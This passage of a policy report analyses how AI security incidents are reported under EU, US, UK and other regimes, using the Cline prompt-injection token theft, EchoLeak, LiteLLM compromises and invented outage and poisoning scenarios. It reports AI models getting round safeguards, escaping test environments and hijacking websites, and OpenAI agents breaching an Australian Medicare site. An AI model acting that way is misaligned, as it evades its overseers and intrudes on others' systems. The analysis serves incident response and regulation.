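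*Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives Cline's account of what followed. The company removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing the credentials that an attacker could have reached. For one of them, it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one working. On 17 February, somebody used that token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed another AI agent, OpenClaw. Cline withdrew the version about eight hours later.

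Developers had downloaded it about 4,000 times by then, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), which relays another site's report. The headline may overstate the number of machines affected, because one machine can account for several downloads. Rizwan says that OpenClaw is legitimate software, that it posed no security risk, and that nobody took any user data. Still, several thousand downloads included a program that users hadn't asked for and that had extensive access to their computers.

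Much worse was possible. Khan, in *Clinejection*, writes that an attacker could have sent malware to millions of developers.

The thief very likely got the token through prompt injection. Rizwan explains how the flaw could have exposed the token but never says outright that it did. The independent investigation *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* says that it did, and that the attacker copied Khan's test before Khan published it. The AI Incident Database says only that the attacker "reportedly" used prompt injection.

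If the investigation is right, Cline had a vulnerability from 21 December and an incident from when someone took the token, some time before 9 February. Removing the agent fixed the vulnerability but didn't end the incident, because the thief still had a working token. A company that fixes an injection flaw therefore also has to find out whether anyone used it while it was open, a period of about seven weeks in Cline's case.

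### What CVE and CVSS measure

EchoLeak is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that gives each known flaw its own number. The number doesn't indicate how serious the flaw is or whether anyone has exploited it.

Severity is the job of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw from 0 to 10. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2025) lists EchoLeak at 9.3, or critical. The score combines how easy the flaw is to exploit with how much damage it could do. An attacker could use EchoLeak over the internet without a login, special conditions or any action by the victim, which gives the highest possible value for ease, 3.89. The potential loss of confidentiality was high, the loss of integrity low and the loss of availability nil, which gives 4.72 for impact. Because the damage could spread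 beyond the flawed component, the formula multiplies the sum by 1.08:

*(3.89 + 4.72) × 1.08 ≈ 9.3*

A CVSS score doesn't count victims. EchoLeak would still score 9.3 if criminals had used it against a thousand companies. CVSS has optional adjustments, including one for whether attack code exists, but they don't measure what an attack did. A threshold such as "report anything above 9" would have included EchoLeak, which has no known victims, and could have missed the Cline theft, which began with how one company had set up its own agent.

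The same public record, in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), also shows that CISA assessed EchoLeak in June 2025 and listed its exploitation as "none". That entry is much closer to what a regulator needs to know when deciding about an incident.

Both systems are also built around a kind of flaw that AI attacks often don't involve. GCVE files EchoLeak under a failure to neutralise "special elements" in text. A program can make special elements such as quotation marks harmless in a database query, but any wording in a prompt might carry an instruction. Microsoft could close the route that Aim found, but the underlying weakness remains.

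Poisoning fits CVE and CVSS even less well. A CVE entry normally identifies a product and the versions that contain the flaw, but a poisoned model may have no faulty code, and several companies may have trained models on the same altered dataset. CVSS also rates the difficulty of an attack only as low or high. One of Hu and colleagues' two triggers succeeded on 92.7% of prompts and the other on 10.5%, in models of the same size, a difference that a two-level rating can barely reflect.

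### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act legally distinguishes a vulnerability from an incident. It covers products with digital elements, which are hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Most of its duties begin in December 2027, but NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms that manufacturers have had to report under Article 14 since 11 September 2026. This duty also covers products already on the market, as the law firm Jones Day (2026) notes.

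Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting a product's security. The European Union (2026) defines a vulnerability as actively exploited when there is "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. An incident is severe if it harms or could harm the product's ability to protect important data or functions, or if it has led or could lead to malicious code in the product or on a user's systems.

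As under NIS2, the manufacturer sends an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report on a severe incident within a month of that notification. For an exploited vulnerability, the final report is due 14 days after a "corrective or mitigating measure" is available. A manufacturer can limit prompt injection but perhaps never correct it, so the deadline in those cases may depend on when a mitigating measure is available.

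Manufacturers report once, through a single platform, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. The report goes to a national response team and normally to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, at the same time. Manufacturers must also tell affected users, and may voluntarily report near misses. Under the Act, reporting alone doesn't increase their liability.

Whether the Act covers an AI product depends mainly on where the software runs. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises guidance the Commission adopted in July. Under this guidance, the Act generally covers software that users download or install, but usually not software they only reach remotely. It would therefore cover a coding assistant on a developer's laptop, but generally not a chatbot in a web browser.

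A product's remote functions count if the manufacturer developed them, or had them developed under its responsibility, and the product can't perform one of its functions without them. A security camera that sends pictures to its maker's own model would probably qualify. This is less clear if the maker rents a general model from another company. Free open-source software is mostly outside the manufacturer's duties, unless the supplier uses it to make money in other ways.

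EchoLeak would probably not have been reportable even if the Act had applied in 2025. The public record lists Copilot as an exclusively hosted service, although a lawyer could argue that it is a remote function of the installed Office programs. Microsoft also fixed the flaw before any known attack, and TechTarget notes that vulnerabilities patched before exploitation don't count as actively exploited.

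Cline's case would have been different, assuming that its open-source tool counted as a commercial product. The flaw was in the company's systems for handling reports and releases, which the Commission's guidance treats as internal, so it may not have been a vulnerability "contained in the product". But the unauthorised release would almost certainly have been a severe incident. Even if OpenClaw was harmless, someone who can publish a release can also publish malicious code, and an incident's possible consequences count under the Act.

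The company would have had to send its early warning by 18 February at the latest. The deadline could have been earlier, because Rizwan credits Khan with identifying signs of compromise in Cline's release process. If Cline had those signs on 9 February, a regulator could ask why it wasn't aware of an incident that day. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, points out that manufacturers don't control how they find out, and that a customer's complaint or a media report can start the 24 hours. Orrick reports that the Commission wants "becoming aware" read in line with existing EU guidance on data breaches. Under that guidance, awareness requires a reasonable degree of certainty, so a company has some time to check a warning but can't leave it unread.

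### A poisoned model discovered eight months late

The dates can be much further apart with poisoned data. Suppose the water company buys its pump model from a software supplier and runs it on its own computers. The year is 2029, when all the rules below should be in force.

- **10 January:** An outsider alters maintenance records that the supplier uses for training.
- **3 March:** The water company installs the finished model.
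- **18 June:** A pump fails without warning and a worker spends a week in hospital. No household loses water, and nobody suspects the model.
- **7 September:** The supplier's engineer finds the altered records while preparing a new version, establishes that an outsider changed them and tells the water company.
- **2 November:** Investigators conclude that the model had learned to overlook this kind of fault and probably caused the June accident.

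| Rule | What starts the clock | Start | First report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's CERT-In directions | Noticing an attack on an AI system | 7 September | The same day, within six hours |
| NIS2, for the water company | Awareness of an incident that could cause severe disruption | Probably 7 September | 8 September |
| Cyber Resilience Act, for the supplier | Awareness of a severe incident affecting the product | Probably 7 September | 8 September |
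| CIRCIA, as proposed | Reasonable belief that a substantial incident has occurred | 7 September or 2 November | 10 September or 5 November |
| Article 73 of the EU AI Act | Awareness that the system probably caused serious harm | 2 November | 17 November |

The Commission's draft guidance would exempt water systems from most of Article 73, so the last row shows how the rule would work in a sector it fully covers. California's SB 53 wouldn't apply because a pump model isn't a frontier model.

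No rule counts from 10 January, when only the outsider knew about the tampering. The eight weeks between September and November matter most, because the supplier may have sold the same model to a dozen other water companies. Under a rule that waits for proof of harm, a regulator might not hear about the tampering until mid-November. A September report would let the other companies check their pumps.

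The supplier could report in September because its engineer had already established that an outsider made the changes. If she had found only an unexplained difference, the supplier would have had good reason to investigate before reporting, but eight weeks would have been too long.

### Tests a company can apply

Companies need something to look for that doesn't require them to know how a model reached its answer. The cases above suggest four signs that a weakness has become an incident:

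- The system disclosed data to someone who wasn't entitled to see it.
- An agent took an action that nobody with authority had asked for, such as changing a record or running a stranger's commands.
- The attacker gained credentials or permissions that he didn't have before, whether or not he has used them.
- The company withdrew a model, or went back to an earlier version, because it had confirmed tampering.

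EchoLeak shows none of these signs, as far as anyone knows. The Cline case showed at least the third before the unauthorised release appeared, so a rule based on that sign would have covered the theft while the damage could still be avoided.

These signs show that an incident exists, but they don't make it significant. The job candidate who gets a model to approve his CV has caused an unauthorised action, but the operator doesn't need to report it to a government. A threshold would also have to depend on how sensitive the data was, what the attacker's new permissions allowed, or how many customers used the model. An operator can usually establish these facts more quickly than it can measure a model's loss of integrity.

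Withdrawal is the easiest of the four signs to abuse, because a company could avoid reporting an incident by leaving a poisoned model in service. A rule could prevent this by also counting confirmed tampering with the data behind any model still in use.

The other three signs depend on good records. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including everything a model reads and writes and every tool it uses. He also suggests watching for failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts before one works. Without such logs, a company that finds an injection flaw may be unable to tell whether anyone exploited it, so a lack of evidence of an attack would mean very little.

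## When the failure of a shared AI service counts

An outage is much easier to notice than a poisoned model, but its full extent can be just as hard to see. Suppose 60 European hospitals use the same AI service to sort incoming scans by urgency, and the service stops for two hours. If each hospital takes 12 scans an hour, each has to sort 24 by hand, which is a nuisance. No single hospital sees the total of 1,440 scans, some of which probably belong to patients who can't wait.

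### What an AI service depends on

The hospital is the operator, and the program it uses to rank the scans is the application. The application may reach the model through a gateway, which is software that passes requests to one or more models and holds the keys to the customer's accounts with their providers. The model provider runs the model, often on a cloud host's computers.

A failure usually affects everything that depends on the failed part. If the cloud host loses a data centre, the model stops, and hospital systems that have nothing to do with AI may stop too. If only the model provider fails, applications built on other models keep working. A broken gateway can cut off an application even when its model is running normally. If the application itself breaks, only its own customers are affected.

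The damage an attacker can do depends on which part of the service he breaches. An attacker who breaches the cloud host may be able to read or alter whatever runs there, including the model. A gateway is an attractive target because it holds keys to several providers. Breaching an application may give him the operator's data even if he never touches the model. In August 2025, attackers stole access tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat assistant sold by the software company Salesloft, and used them to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's security researchers said more than 700 organisations may have been affected.

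Operators often don't know all their suppliers. A hospital might buy a second scan-sorting application as a backup and find during an outage that both use the same model provider.

### Three failures at LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a gateway that gives developers access to hundreds of language models. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), on Mozilla.ai's blog, reports over 95 million downloads of it a month. At 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026, a malicious version appeared on PyPI, the public site where programmers download Python software, and a second followed soon after. The code stole cloud credentials, database passwords and keys to AI services.

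Accounts differ on how long people could download the compromised LiteLLM packages. Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, give a figure of about 40 minutes in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026). NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026), an alert for the English health service, says PyPI quarantined the packages at 13:38, three hours after the first appeared. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) also reports 434,000 affected software pipelines, but its summary is AI-generated, so both figures need some caution.

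LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), a running public notice, listed safe versions and pointed to scripts that users had written to search for the bad ones. Users then had to check for themselves whether they had lost anything.

LiteLLM was compromised again on 21 October. This time its own release system built, signed and published the malicious version, so checking the signature would not have warned users. LiteLLM (2026) announced the compromise that day and published its root cause analysis two days later, acknowledging that some of its early statements had been wrong or incomplete. The reporting duty in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act had begun less than six weeks earlier. Whether the duty applied would depend partly on whether the free version counted as a commercial product, since the private version for paying customers was unaffected.

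Between those two attacks, from 7 to 9 September, a programming error in LiteLLM repeatedly crashed one large customer's gateway servers, and thousands of requests failed. The error made the gateway's record of failed requests roughly double in size with every retry, until the servers ran out of memory. It did serious damage only because the customer's model provider kept failing while a separate database was unreachable. LiteLLM rated the incident "medium" because it affected one customer.

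### The numbers in NIS2

NIS2's general test sets no minimum for how long an outage must last or how many people it must affect. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* sets those numbers for cloud companies, data centres, managed service providers (which run or maintain other organisations' computer systems) and some other digital businesses. The EU's legal database lists the regulation as in force, and the figures below come from the text adopted in October 2024.

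| What happens | Cloud or managed service | Data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Complete outage | More than 30 minutes | Any length |
| Limited availability | More than an hour, for over 5% of EU users or over 1 million, whichever is smaller | More than an hour, for any number of users |
| Suspected malicious act compromises the service's data | Always significant | Always significant |
| Other compromise of the service's data | Over 5% of EU users or over 1 million, whichever is smaller | No separate figure |
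| Someone compromises physical access | No separate test | Always significant |

Availability is limited when a service is considerably slower than usual or lacks some of its functions. The two user thresholds are equal for a service with 20 million EU users. For a service with 100 million, an outage affecting just over 1% of them is enough.

Several further tests apply to all these companies. An incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, any of the following:

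- direct financial loss to the company of more than €500,000 or 5% of its previous year's turnover, whichever is lower;
- the theft of the company's trade secrets, which would presumably include the weights of a model it keeps to itself;
- a death or considerable damage to someone's health.

A successful break-in that looks malicious also counts if it could cause severe disruption, even if the intruder has done nothing yet. Scheduled maintenance doesn't count. Smaller incidents count as one significant incident if they have the same apparent root cause, happen at least twice within six months and together exceed the financial threshold.

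None of these figures measures the quality of a model's answers. If an update makes the scan-sorting model overlook a fifth of urgent cases, the service still runs at normal speed with all its functions. The provider might have to report a danger to health or a loss of data integrity, but the outage figures would not help it decide whether to report.

### Whether an AI model provider is covered

None of the categories mentions AI. NIS2 defines a cloud computing service as one that lets customers remotely access, and administer on demand, a "scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources". This wording comes from Springlex (2024), a website that inserts the definitions into the law's text.

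A company that sells access to its model over the internet fits much of this definition, because its customers share the computers and use more or less computing as they need it. But a hospital that sends in a scan and receives a ranking doesn't administer any computing, so the company could argue that it sells answers, not computing resources. The argument seems weak, because users of ordinary online software don't administer the computers either, and NIS2's preamble treats such software as a form of cloud computing. Still, the company can't be certain whether the definition covers it until a regulator or a court decides.

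A company that only publishes model weights for others to download would not be a cloud provider under either reading. A company that installs and maintains a model in a hospital looks more like a managed service provider.

The answer matters most when the model provider's own software fails on a cloud that is working normally. The cloud host then has nothing to report. If NIS2 does not cover the model provider, only the hospitals could be required to report the failure.

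### The two-hour outage under NIS2

Suppose the model provider sells the scan-sorting service itself, counts as a cloud company and has 400,000 users in the EU. It must include its business customers' staff in that number. The 60 hospitals each have 300 staff who use the service, which makes 18,000 in all.

If the service fails for everyone, the provider must report, because two hours is over the 30-minute limit. If it fails only for the hospitals, availability is limited and the user thresholds apply. The 18,000 hospital staff are 4.5% of users, so the outage falls just short of the threshold. With ten more hospitals, the share would be 5.25% and the provider would have to report. A regulator could also treat the hospital version as a separate service. The outage would then be complete, and the percentage of users affected wouldn't matter.

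The provider then has to consider its losses. It pays each hospital €2,000 in compensation and spends €80,000 on repairs, a total of €200,000. That is below the €500,000 threshold, but it would exceed the €150,000 threshold for a start-up with a turnover of €3 million. The hospitals' overtime costs don't count towards the provider's loss, even if they come to €900,000. If the same fault occurred twice more within six months at the same cost, the total would be €600,000, and the provider would have to report the three outages as one significant incident.

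The health test could make all this arithmetic unnecessary. A provider that knows its service sorts emergency scans will struggle to deny that a two-hour outage could seriously harm a patient. But a company that supplies a general model for somebody else's application may not know that hospitals use it, and the regulation doesn't require the company to collect information it can't access.

The hospitals use NIS2's general test, because the numerical thresholds don't apply to them. A hospital whose doctors sorted all 24 scans within a few minutes probably has nothing to report. One that had to send ambulances elsewhere probably suffered severe disruption, and would have to submit an early warning within 24 hours.

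### The same outage under CIRCIA

If the hospitals were American, the cause of the outage would matter more than the number of users. CIRCIA's provision on third parties covers both unauthorised access and disruption caused by the compromise of a supplier. Nobody entered the hospitals' systems, so the hospitals would have to judge how badly the outage disrupted their work.

CISA's proposed rule gives a similar example, in which a critical access hospital (usually a small rural one) can't operate because ransomware has hit its medical records software supplier. The hospital must report the incident, but the supplier must report only if the rule covers it and it has suffered a substantial incident itself. Harm to many customers can meet that second condition if the combined effect substantially disrupts the supplier's own business, but harm to one customer isn't enough.

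CISA also notes that losing a public website for a few minutes, which is normally trivial, may be significant for a webmail company because the website is a core part of what it sells. The same seems to apply to a company that sells an AI service online.

The table assumes that the laws cover both the provider and the hospitals.

| Who decides whether to report | NIS2, after an accident | CIRCIA as proposed, after an attack on the provider | CIRCIA as proposed, after a known accident |
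|---|---|---|---|
| Provider, when every customer loses the service | Yes | Probably | No |
| Provider, when only the 60 hospitals lose it | If patients could have come to serious harm, or its losses exceed the threshold | Depends on the damage to its own systems and business | No |
| Hospital that sent ambulances elsewhere | Probably | Probably | No |
| Hospital whose doctors sorted the scans quickly | Probably not | Probably not | No |

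### How DORA decides

DORA, the EU's law on technology risks in finance, combines several measures. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), an incident is major if it affects critical services and meets at least two of these thresholds:

- it affects more than 10% of the clients who use the service, more than 100,000 clients, more than 30% of the financial firms the company deals with through it, more than 10% of a normal day's transactions, or any especially important client;
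- it affects the firm's reputation, for example through media coverage or repeated complaints;
- it lasts more than 24 hours, or causes more than two hours of downtime in technology that supports a critical function;
- it affects at least two EU member states;
- it compromises data in a way that harms the firm's business or its ability to meet regulatory requirements;
- it costs the firm more than €100,000.

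A malicious break-in that could lead to data losses is major without a second threshold.

Suppose a bank has 300,000 clients who make payments through it, and it uses the same AI service to check those payments for fraud. The outage delays payments for 40,000 of them, about 13%, which meets the client threshold. The outage lasts exactly two hours, which does not exceed the two-hour threshold, but the bank must keep counting until it has made the delayed payments. If that takes another 45 minutes, the bank has met two thresholds and has a major incident.

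The condition on critical services improves on counting users alone. Under the NIS2 figures, 18,000 people who can't sort emergency scans count the same as 18,000 who can't make slides. But some of DORA's thresholds are very easy to meet. A ten-minute failure of a critical service could count if a newspaper reported it and it affected a few clients in another country.

DORA's test also makes the bank responsible for reporting its supplier's failure. If 50 banks lose the same service, their supervisors may receive 50 reports and have to work out that all of them describe one event.

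### Whether an accident is a security incident

An accidental outage qualifies as an incident under NIS2, which defines incidents by their effect on data and services. Under CIRCIA, the American law, an outage doesn't qualify once it is known to be accidental. The American approach makes sense for an agency that wants to warn other organisations about attackers, because an accident involves no attacker.

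Judging an outage by its cause works less well in the first hours, when people often don't know the cause. On 18 November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, cut many people off from ChatGPT and other services. Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack. They later found that a change to one of their own databases had doubled the size of a file used to detect bots, and that this had caused the fault. An operator that waits to learn whether an outage was malicious may be unable to serve its own customers in the meantime.

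Accidental failures of a shared service also show how much people depend on it, which is a good reason to count them, because an attacker could exploit the same dependence. But outages are common, and a security agency that received a report of each one could miss the attacks among them. Minimum thresholds for duration and number of users affected exclude most small outages, and the regulator for hospitals or banks could handle the remaining accidents without involving the security agency.

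### Who adds up the harm

In the hospital example, the provider knows how many customers lost the service but not what happened to their patients, and each hospital knows only about its own patients. If 58 of the 60 hospitals decide that their disruption was too small to report, the regulator hears from two and may mistake the outage for a local problem.

NIS2 partly addresses this by making the provider count its customers' staff as users. It does less about financial harm. In July 2026, LiteLLM made a mistake that stopped some customers from reusing earlier work by Anthropic's models. The answers stayed correct, but daily spending doubled or tripled for the teams of customers who reported the problem. Those extra costs would count toward a threshold based on the provider's own losses only if the provider compensated its customers.

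CIRCIA's test for access through a supplier would work better after an attack like the one on LiteLLM in March. Every covered organisation whose systems the malicious code accessed would probably have to report, however little it lost, so CISA could see how far the attack had spread. The test would not help with the hospital outage, because nobody gained access to the customers' systems.

The provider could also tell the regulator which critical operators lost the service, so that the regulator can ask them about the effects, but the provider would have to know who its customers are. Fein and colleagues, who are lawyers, advise companies to require prompt notice of incidents in their supplier contracts, which would at least tell each hospital what had happened. Neither method works well for free software, because anyone can download it without signing a contract or leaving a name.

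### Should regulators designate AI providers as critical?

A regulator that designates a company as critical can supervise it directly instead of relying on the company's customers to do so. Britain and the EU already do this with some technology suppliers to financial firms.

The case for designation is that no hospital or bank can manage this risk alone. A hospital can't inspect a large model provider's systems or make it keep spare capacity, and it doesn't know how many other hospitals would compete for a substitute during an outage. A regulator could require the provider to test its recovery plans and to identify the critical services that depend on it. These requirements could apply before the first serious outage, whereas a duty to report begins only after something has gone wrong.

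Opponents of designation can argue that an AI model is easier to replace than a cloud host. A company that uses a gateway may be able to switch models by changing a setting, so the market already limits the damage from a failure. Providers' market shares can also change within months, and a regulator could finish designating a company just as its customers were leaving. Designation might also strengthen the largest companies, since they can most easily afford the supervision and customers might see designation as a mark of quality. If the regulator already supervises the cloud host, supervising the model provider too could duplicate some of the work.

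The argument about switching is weaker for critical services than for ordinary ones. A hospital that has tested its scan-sorting application with one model can't assume that another will rank the same patients as urgent. If 60 hospitals switched at once, they might also overload the second provider. But if a hospital can safely go back to sorting scans by hand, the provider probably isn't critical to it.

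Regulators need to know which organizations depend on which suppliers before they can settle this. DORA already requires financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts, which supervisors use when deciding which suppliers to designate. Similar registers for hospitals and utilities would cost less than designation and would show whether it was needed. They would have to list the model and gateway behind an application as well as the application the hospital pays for. A regulator that looked only at the largest AI companies could easily overlook a gateway supplier like LiteLLM.

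## What a threshold changes in reporting and response

A regulator has to decide how many incident reports it wants, even if it knows which hospitals depend on which AI models. If the threshold is too high, companies will keep quiet about some serious events, but if it is too low, they will send so many reports that the regulator may overlook the serious ones. The four views disagree mainly about which of these errors is worse. Requiring serious harm limits useless reports, while near-miss reporting is meant to reveal events that would otherwise stay hidden. The ordinary cyber rules accept some of both errors, and a list of named events resolves the trade-off only for the events on it.

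### An invented year of 1,000 events

Suppose companies in one country see 1,000 security events involving AI in a year, 20 of them serious. All the numbers in this example are invented. Under a strict rule, the companies report 30 events, including 8 of the serious ones. Under a loose rule, they report 400, including 19 of the serious ones. An analyst needs three hours to triage each report (check it and decide who should act on it).

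| Rule | Reports | Serious events the agency finds | Serious events it misses | Hours of triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 30 | 8 | 12 | 90 |
| Loose | 400 | 19 | 1 | 1,200 |
| Loose, with a quick first look | 400 | 17 | 3 | 400 |

The loose rule catches 11 additional serious events for 1,110 more hours of work, or about 101 hours for each. That time is well spent if an early warning could keep a hospital running. Companies also have to write the reports. If each one takes five hours, they will spend 150 hours under the strict rule and 2,000 under the loose one.

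The advantage of the loose rule nearly disappears if the agency is short of staff. With only 600 hours a year, analysts who took reports in order of arrival would get through 200 of the 400 and find nine or ten serious events, hardly more than under the strict rule. They would leave the other 200 reports unread, including about half of the serious ones.

In the last row, an analyst spends 15 minutes on each report and then three hours on each of the 100 that look worst. The analyst wrongly sets aside two serious events in the first pass, but the agency still finds more than twice as many as under the strict rule and stays within its 600 hours. So the number of reports an agency can handle depends heavily on how well it sorts them.

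A real regulator could not fill in the column of missed events, because it wouldn't know about them, but it could count useless reports every week. So when people debate where to set the threshold, those who think there are too many reports will usually have better data than those who think there are too few, whichever side is right.

### How many reports to expect

The best official forecast is in CISA's 2024 proposal for the CIRCIA rule, which estimated that the agency would receive 210,525 reports of all kinds by the end of 2033. Spread evenly over the eight years from 2026, that is about 26,000 a year, or 72 a day. The rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, so each would send a report about once every 12 years on average. Delays to the rule have since pushed those dates back.

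Some of these reports would repeat information the government already has. The organisations include 72,000 defence contractors and subcontractors that already report cyber incidents to the Defense Department, according to Infosecurity Magazine. CIRCIA provides for a council to reconcile overlapping federal rules. Until the council does so, a contractor may have to send several forms about the same intrusion.

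CISA could reduce the volume of reports by raising the bar for incidents or by exempting more small organisations. The law firm Wiley Rein reports that in February 2026 the agency asked industry for examples of incidents that should not count as substantial, and whether to change or drop the size limits that decide which organisations must report. Raising the bar would remove only small events, while exempting more small organisations would remove all their events, including the worst ones. Some small companies matter a great deal to AI, because the company behind a gateway such as LiteLLM can hold keys for thousands of customers without having many employees. CISA also asked for criteria on open-source code and code repositories, so it seems aware of this problem.

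Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped with 429 incidents in the year to August 2025, according to its annual review. It considered 204 of them nationally significant, and 18 of those highly significant. The figures cover cyber incidents of every kind, and the Centre doesn't hear of every attack, so they are little help in estimating how often AI systems are involved.

Three of the four categories of reportable incident in California's AI transparency law require harm. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, nevertheless complained that the law makes developers prepare for "hypothetical risks" instead of "actual, demonstrable harms", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). The state's first annual count of critical safety incidents is not due until 2027.

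*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article that relies on unnamed sources, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in September. That would be roughly as many as CISA expected in a year from all of American critical infrastructure, but the two figures measure different things. The sources were counting occasions on which a model took a step that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as getting round safeguards, escaping from test environments, setting up messageboards or hijacking websites. They included failed as well as successful attempts, in both testing and real use, and in some of the tests the companies were trying to provoke bad behaviour. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused any harm outside the companies.

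The total is plausible given how much developers test. Mills reports that the companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. A model that misbehaved in 5% of 400,000 runs would produce 20,000 incidents. Anthropic reports that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape from a test environment in 1.5% of runs in which it could not complete the task any other way, so that rate does not apply to all runs.

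If developers had to report each of these incidents separately, and an agency took three hours to open a file on each, 20,000 reports would take 60,000 hours, or a year's full-time work for about 35 people. A developer could instead report most of them as totals in a periodic report and send separate notices for the few that reached somebody else's system. The agency would still have to trust the developer's sorting or check samples of it.

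### Eighty-four days before Australia knew

On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's agents breached a website that Services Australia, the agency responsible for health and welfare payments, uses to report Medicare statistics. OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. The agents accessed both public and non-public files, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the case public later that month.

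An agency that doesn't know about an intrusion can't close the way in or check whether someone else has used it. It may also lose the evidence. Zack Finstad of the technology company Logically told Infosecurity Magazine that some systems keep only 30 days of records, which doesn't help a company that discovers an incident after 60. If the Medicare site had kept its logs for 30 days, the oldest entry on 10 September would have dated from 11 August. Logs kept for 90 days would still have covered the breach, with six days to spare.

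A reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay, because deadlines run from when a company learns of a breach. If OpenAI had learned of this one on 15 August, a 72-hour rule would have required notice by 18 August, more than three weeks earlier than it was given. Only better monitoring could have shortened the 58 days before the discovery.

The case also shows a gap in who receives reports. California's SB 53 would probably not have required a report, since nobody is known to have been hurt. If it had, the report would have gone to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and state officials would then have had to warn the Australian government. When a developer's agents enter another organisation's system, telling that organisation directly is usually the quickest useful step, and a rule could require this alongside any report to a government.

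### Who reports, and to whom

The table sets out the main regimes as they stand in December 2026.

| Regime | Who reports | Trigger | Clock | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA, US (not yet in force) | Covered organisations in critical infrastructure | Substantial cyber incident or ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours for a payment | CISA |
| NIS2, EU | Organisations in listed sectors | Significant incident | 24 hours, then 72 hours | National response team or authority |
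| DORA, EU | Financial firms | Major technology incident | 4 hours after classing it as major, and within 24 hours of awareness | Financial supervisor |
| Cyber Resilience Act, EU | Manufacturers of connected products | Actively exploited vulnerability or severe incident | 24 hours, then 72 hours | National response team and ENISA |
| AI Act, Article 73 (delayed to December 2027 or later) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authority |
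| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Providers of the most capable general models | Serious incident; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days for signatories | AI Office |
| SB 53, California | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases |
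| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | State authorities |
| SB 315, Illinois (reports from January 2028) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| CERT-In directions, India | Organisations generally | Listed attacks, including attacks on AI systems | 6 hours | CERT-In |
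| Incident reporting rules, China | Network operators | Incident in one of the top three of four grades | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others | Sector authority and police, or the provincial cyberspace office |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, UK (not yet law) | Regulated organisations | Qualifying incident | 24 hours, then 72 hours | Regulator and National Cyber Security Centre |
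| Moran's bill, US (not passed) | Designated AI developers | Listed events | 7 days | Commerce Department |

The panel of experts that advised Governor Newsom recommended in November that California shorten its 15-day reporting deadline to 48 hours and require reports of more kinds of incident, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) adds that these would include losses of control such as the attack on Hugging Face. Requiring more kinds of report would make far more difference than shortening the deadline. OpenAI told the public about its part in that attack a day after discovering it, but the law didn't require it to tell the state.

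A 48-hour deadline also makes reports less accurate. In its slides for NIST, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members would have to meet such deadlines, advises governments against timelines too short for thorough analysis. European rules require very little at first and more later, which seems right for AI. A developer can report within two days that its agents entered somebody's server, but probably not why they did it.

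### Severity scales decide who acts

A report only alerts an agency to an incident. Governments use separate severity scales to decide who should respond and how urgently.

The American scale supports Presidential Policy Directive 41, which President Obama issued in July 2016. The directive calls a cyber incident significant if it is likely to result in demonstrable harm to national security interests, foreign relations or the economy, or to public confidence, civil liberties or public health and safety. Related incidents can count together. The scale runs from 0 to 5:

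- **0, baseline:** an inconsequential event, or one that nobody has yet confirmed.
- **1, low:** unlikely to affect any of the interests in the directive.
- **2, medium:** may affect them.
- **3, high:** likely to have a demonstrable impact on them.
- **4, severe:** likely to have a significant impact on them.
- **5, emergency:** an imminent threat to infrastructure on a wide scale, to the stability of the government or to people's lives.

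Agencies handle incidents at levels 0 to 2 through their ordinary procedures. An incident at level 3 or above is significant, and the government can set up a joint group to coordinate the response. The FBI leads the investigation of the attackers, CISA leads assistance to victims, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence work.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre uses six categories, with 1 the most serious.

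| Category | Typical effect | Who leads the response |
|---|---|---|
| 1, national emergency | Lasting disruption of essential services or damage to national security, with severe consequences or loss of life | Ministers, with the Centre coordinating |
| 2, highly significant | Serious impact on central government, essential services, much of the population or the economy | The Centre, with ministers if necessary |
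| 3, significant | Serious impact on a large organisation or local government, or considerable risk to essential services | The Centre, working with the National Crime Agency |
| 4, substantial | Serious impact on a medium-sized organisation, or considerable risk to a large one | The Centre or the police |
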